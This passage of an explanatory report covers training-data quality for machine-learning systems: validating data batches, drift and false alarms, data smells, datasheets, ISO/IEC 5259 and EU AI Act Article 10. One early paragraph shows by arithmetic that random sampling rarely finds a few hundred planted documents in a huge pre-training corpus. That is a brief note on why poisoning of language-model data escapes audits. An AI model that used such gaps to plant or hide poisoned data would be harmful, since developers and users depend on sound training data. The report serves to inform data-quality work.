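Many of the causes are the same. Developers wrote bug reports and code changes for their colleagues, so tasks that a script builds from them lack whatever the developers left out. The developers who wrote the pylint tests knew the name of the new function, and those who left report numbers out of their commit messages knew which bug they were fixing.

Outliers are not always errors, and the same is true of tasks that a model never solves. Such a task is worth checking, but the model's failure alone is not a reason to delete it. In the SWE-Gym sample, about a quarter of the never-solved tasks had no test that rejects correct fixes. Deleting every hard task would also remove the ones from which a stronger model could learn most.

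Researchers who study coding agents have an advantage over those who study defects. If they suspect that a test is too strict, they can write another correct fix and run the test on it. Someone still has to decide whether the alternative fix is reasonable, but the result is better evidence than a model's prediction that a label is wrong.

Pre-training datasets are too large for people to check in full. A person who read 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 50,000 years to read the 2 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-Coder. Checking a random sample, the standard remedy for defect data, still works for common faults, such as those Semgrep flagged in 5% of Python functions, but it usually misses rare ones. If a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 planted ones, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 97.5% chance of containing none of them. An auditor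 who did find one might not recognize it, because there is no bug report or fix to compare it with.

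## How do engineering teams and regulators try to keep training data sound?

Researchers usually study a fixed data set, but a company that runs a model receives new data every day, retrains the model on it, and has to notice when something goes wrong. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when given bad input, while a model given wrong numbers keeps producing answers, only worse ones.

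*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), by Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, describes what can happen if the sound stops working in a new release of a social media app. Every feature that describes how people respond to sound is then wrong for users who have installed the update, and the model that ranks their news feed may become less accurate. If the company retrains the model on that day's data, the new version also learns from the wrong values.

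### Failures that surface years later

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google call such failures data cascades, in which a data problem causes harm further along and the harm grows over time. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), they interviewed 53 people between May and July 2020 who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West Africa. Among those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

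| Cause | Share of people affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The real world was messier than the training data | 54.7% | Weather shifted traffic cameras slightly, and the model failed to detect violations |
| The developers did not know the subject well enough | 43.4% | A model predicted where poachers would strike, but its data lacked most past attacks |
| The people collecting the data had other priorities | 32.1% | Field staff left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
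| Nobody had documented the data properly | 20.8% | A team lost four months of medical robotics data after partners changed the format |

Failures of the first type took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the model was in use. Teams often collected their training data under controlled conditions, so a model for detecting eye disease, for instance, had not been trained on images taken with dust on the lens. Most teams did not measure the data directly. They tracked the accuracy or F1 score of the whole system, which can reveal a problem but not which data caused it.

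Pay and prestige also affected data quality. Developers said that building new models leads to publications and jobs, while work on data goes unnoticed. One community health worker in India lost interest in recording data carefully because the job paid 3,000 rupees a month regardless of quality. Data quality reportedly rose where a project gave its data collectors immediate feedback on it.

The 92% is not a failure rate for AI projects in general, because the researchers sought out people working where mistakes endanger lives or livelihoods, found many of them through professional contacts, and relied on what they remembered. Three-quarters of the teams had to collect their data from scratch, which a company with years of its own records does not have to do.

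A more recent study suggests that experienced companies have related problems. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked in automotive and other safety-critical fields. Participants described teams that each look after one data source, model or check, with nobody responsible for the whole chain, so a fault can pass through several stages that look correct on their own. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

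They also described a newer kind of fault that is not in the training data. AI agents keep notes from earlier work and reuse them, and one coding agent behaved strangely until its users cleared its corrupted memory. Only three participants discussed agent memory in any depth, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### Testing every new batch

Programmers write unit tests, small automatic checks that run whenever someone changes the code. In *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (2018), Schelter, Lange and colleagues at Amazon applied the idea to data. Google built a similar system, and *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), by Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, reports that hundreds of its product teams used it to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) a day. Such checks generally work like this:

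1. **Infer a schema.** A program goes through a batch of data that the team trusts and lists the columns, the type of value in each, whether values may be missing, and the range or set of permitted values.
2. **Correct the schema.** An engineer loosens limits that merely reflect the sample. If the oldest customer in it is 88, the limit for age should still be higher.
3. **Test each new batch.** The program reports missing columns, wrong types and forbidden values.
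4. **Compare the batch with earlier ones.** A large change in a column's average, spread or share of missing values is called drift.
5. **Compare training data with live data.** Different programs often prepare the two. If one counts blank lines in a file's length and the other does not, the model gets a different feature in use from the one it learned.
6. **Warn or stop.** The team holds back a bad batch until someone has looked at it.

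Amazon illustrates its data tests with a video service that collects viewing logs. The tests require a customer number in every record, a start time before the end time, and no more distinct titles than the service offers. The system gives a warning if a batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the earlier average, and reports an error if it is more than four. Another test trains a small model to predict a viewer's country from postcode and city, and gives a warning if the model's precision is below 99%. *Deequ*, which describes Amazon's software library for these tests, reports that the library can also profile a large data set and suggest tests for it.

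For steps 4 and 5, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

D = largest value, over all x, of |share of old values up to x − share of new values up to x|

If 60% of the training files have at most 200 lines but only 35% of the live files do, D is at least 0.25. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

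### A sensor that changes units

Suppose a company predicts breakdowns in outdoor pumps from the air temperature. Its training data run from −10 to 40 °C, so the schema accepts only values in that range. One January, a software update switches the sensors to Fahrenheit:

reading = 1.8 × temperature in Celsius + 32

| True temperature | New reading | Range check |
|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 23 | Passes |
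| 2 °C | 35.6 | Passes |
| 4 °C | 39.2 | Passes |
| 10 °C | 50 | Fails |
| 30 °C | 86 | Fails |

The check accepts every reading taken at 4.4 °C or below. On a freezing day the whole batch passes, and the model treats the pumps as if they were in summer heat. If the update had come in July, the first batch would have failed. The check can also fail correct data, since a true 41 °C in a heatwave lies outside the range. Range checks share both weaknesses with other outlier tests.

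Comparing averages may reveal the fault in January, depending on which past days are used. If the true average is 2 °C, the new readings average 35.6. Suppose daily averages over the past year have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 9. The new average is only 2.4 standard deviations above that mean, which would not trigger even a warning under Amazon's example rule. If daily averages from earlier Januaries have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the new average is 8.4 standard deviations above their mean.

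If only one of 20 sensors switches, the overall average rises by 33.6 / 20, or about 1.7 degrees, and neither comparison triggers an alarm. To catch the switch, the team would have to check each sensor against its neighbours.

### Too many alarms

Adding more checks on training data also adds false alarms. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, and a system tests the daily average of each and flags any that is more than three standard deviations from its mean. If the averages follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them will cross that limit by chance, causing about 27 false alarms a day. A limit of four standard deviations cuts this to less than one a day, but misses more real faults.

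Shankar and colleagues studied pipelines with tens of thousands of features, where corrupted data got past the existing schema checks. Engineers had abandoned an earlier tool that required them to set alarm thresholds by hand. Ignoring alarms is risky, but each alarm that engineers obey blocks retraining and leaves an ageing model in service.

Many false alarms come from regular changes in the data. People use an app differently at weekends, for example, so a check that compares Monday with Sunday falsely reports drift every week. The researchers therefore stored a summary of each day's data and compared each new day with many earlier ones. They also grouped features that tend to move together, so that one fault does not set off many separate alarms. In a case study on the company's own pipelines, their method's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

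That result depends on how the researchers defined a corrupted day. They counted a day as corrupted only if the retrained model performed worse afterward. This definition excludes faults that don't lower measured performance, including wrong labels that the model reproduces and the test set shares.

Gopinath and colleagues found in 2026 that teams still rely on rules, samples and human inspection to check their data. An engineer working on driving data said that no script can tell when a lane marking is in the wrong place, and that nobody has time to check every marking. The engineer's team trains a first model, runs it on all the data, and sends back the sequences with unusually high error. This method is close to classification filtering, and it too misses mistakes that annotators make regularly.

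### Data smells

A "code smell" is a feature of a program that often accompanies a fault, such as a very long function. A data smell is the equivalent in a data set. Numbers stored as text are a typical case. Every digit may be right, but a program that sorts text compares it character by character, so it ranks 9 above both 10 and 100.

*Data Smells* (2022) ran automatic detectors on 246 randomly chosen data sets from Kaggle, a site where people share data. Three had no smells, 120 had three to five suspicious columns, and 45 had more than ten. The data sets averaged about eight columns, so the detectors often flagged a large share of a table. In one set of COVID-19 cases, the date column left out the year, which causes no problem until someone adds data from a second year. *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022) examined 25 data sets and identified 14 recurring problems, which it attributes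 partly to poor documentation and a lack of common standards for collecting data.

*Data Smells* considers the number of suspicious columns manageable. That is fair for a person with one table of eight columns, who can read five column descriptions in minutes. But if 243 of 246 data sets have a smell, finding one does little to show which data sets are unsafe to use. Neither study measured how many of the smells were errors or how much they harmed a model.

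### What documentation can add

A detector can flag a date that lacks a year, but only someone who knows how the data came about can supply it. In 2021, Gebru and colleagues published a proposal that every data set should come with a datasheet recording what the data contain, how people collected them and what they are for. According to Gopinath and colleagues, such documents are meant to keep people from using data for unsuitable purposes.

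The clearest case in their interviews concerns car crashes. The most violent impacts destroy a vehicle's recording equipment, so a team could study data from 10,000 crashes and think it understood the subject without seeing any of the worst ones. The participant estimated that the missing data covered the 10% of crashes that matter most, including 95% of the fatal accidents. A batch check could miss this gap because it tests only the rows that arrive, and those could all be correct and look like the previous batch. A description of the equipment would let a reader work out which crashes are missing.

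Detailed notes can also save data that would otherwise be lost. Two participants in Sambasivan and colleagues' study had one chance to record data in a Nordic sea, so they planned the collection and took field notes. When part of the data later looked wrong, a note of when the crew had stopped for lunch helped them explain the problem and keep much of the data. A clean energy project without such records had to guess which times its power plant readings referred to, and matched them wrongly with satellite images.

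Companies also need documentation to know whether they may use the data at all. One participant who trains language models accepts only text with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, and no test of the text itself can show whether it has either.

A datasheet is reliable only if someone keeps it current. If the pump company's datasheet says "Celsius" and nobody edits it after the update, it will mislead the next reader. People in software engineering often seem to neglect documentation, since more than half of the studies that Bosu and MacDonell reviewed did not describe how the data were collected.

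### Faults that pass every check

Schelter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy. A value is syntactically accurate if it is one of the permitted values, and semantically accurate if it matches the real thing. If a red product is recorded as "blue", the value passes a syntactic check, but a size such as "XL" in the colour column would fail. Most label errors in defect data would also pass such a check, because "clean" is always a permitted label.

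The test that predicts one column from others can sometimes find such an error. If the product's name contains the word "red", a model can assign "blue" a low probability. There may be no such clue for a file with an unreported bug.

| Fault | Type and range checks | Comparison with earlier batches | What else could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers arrive as text | Find it | May find it | – |
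| Fahrenheit readings on a warm day | Find it | Finds it | – |
| Fahrenheit readings on a cold day | Miss it | Finds it if the earlier days are similar | A second sensor |
| Labels wrong from the start | Miss it | Misses it, as earlier batches have the same error | Reading a sample of the original records |
| Severe crashes never recorded | Miss it | Misses it | Knowing how the equipment works |
| Confounding | Miss it | Usually misses it | Comparing similar cases, or an experiment |

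Confounding passes data checks because no value is wrong. In the example of class size and coupling, the old and new projects each had 100 large classes, 100 highly coupled ones and 50 defective ones. A system that compares the projects one column at a time would find no difference, even though a model trained only on coupling in the old project fails in the new one.

Amazon's system lets users set limits on correlations between columns. A test of this kind would detect that the correlation between size and coupling changed from 0.6 in the old project to −0.6 in the new one, but it could not reveal that size accounted for the link between coupling and defects in the old project, where the correlation between size and coupling was stable.

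### Standards for data quality

International standards describe which properties of data organisations should consider and how to manage them. ISO/IEC 25012 covers data in computer systems generally, while ISO/IEC 5259, a series that began to appear in 2024, covers data for analytics and machine learning. Its first five parts cover, in order, terminology, quality measures, requirements for managing quality, a process for preparing and labelling data, and oversight by an organisation's leadership. Besides familiar characteristics such as accuracy, the second part includes some that matter mainly when a model learns from the data, such as balance and representativeness.

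A company can use the series to decide what to measure and who is responsible for it, which would address the lack of ownership that practitioners complained about in 2026. Because the standards do not supply true labels, a company that measures accuracy still has to find something to compare its records with, through the same audits and cross-checks that researchers use.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

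The European Union has turned some of these aims into law. Article 10 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit decisions, and AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A defect predictor that only tells a team which files to test would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Davenport (2025) quotes this wording in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, slides for a talk by the head of a European standards working group. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, these requirements also cover the data's labels. The Future of Life Institute,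 a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the passage on its website.

The article also regulates how developers work. According to the copy of the text at activeMind.legal, they have to:

- state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- assess whether they have enough suitable data;
- look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take steps against them;
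- identify gaps that prevent them from complying, and work out how to close them.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay these duties. They will apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, these are delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, explains that the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

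The amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the requirement on errors. It moves the rules on correcting bias with sensitive personal data, such as people's health or ethnic origin, into a new article and extends the permission to developers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and must delete them afterwards. Developers of high-risk systems that do not involve training a model must meet the quality requirements only for their test data.

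### Can anyone measure compliance?

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", without qualification. Critics asked how anyone could enforce that, and evidence from software data supports them. Nobody can certify that a file has no bugs, so no defect data set could have met the requirement. The final wording can at least be satisfied, but the summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page still says that the data must be free of errors, which is stricter than the legal text below it.

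The qualifier makes it harder to tell when a developer has done enough. Herzig and colleagues spent 725 hours checking 7,401 bug reports. The law does not specify whether a company with a million records must check all of them this way, a sample, or only the kinds of record in which errors are likely to hurt someone. The number of errors found in a sample also depends on the rules for unclear cases, as the two audits of Devign showed, so a developer could report fewer errors by choosing a more lenient rule.

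"Sufficiently representative" raises a similar difficulty, because someone first has to decide what the data should represent. The 10,000 recorded crashes may represent recorded crashes very well but not all crashes. The two demands can also conflict, because an automatic cleaner that deletes unusual records lowers the apparent error rate but can remove correct records of rare cases.

The vague wording can reasonably be defended, because an error rate that is harmless in a system for sorting job adverts could be dangerous in a medical device. A fixed limit would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. The article ties its demands to the system's purpose, which follows the widely accepted idea that data are good if they are fit for their use.

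The duties about process are easier to inspect. An assessor can check whether a company wrote down what its data are supposed to measure, and can ask why the crash data contain so few fatal accidents. But complete paperwork does not make the data correct, as shown by the project records that were graded mainly by how many fields a company had filled in.

A developer who follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so much will depend on these standards. The amended Act requires the Commission to request them "without undue delay". Until they exist, developers and assessors have to decide for themselves how many wrong labels are acceptable.
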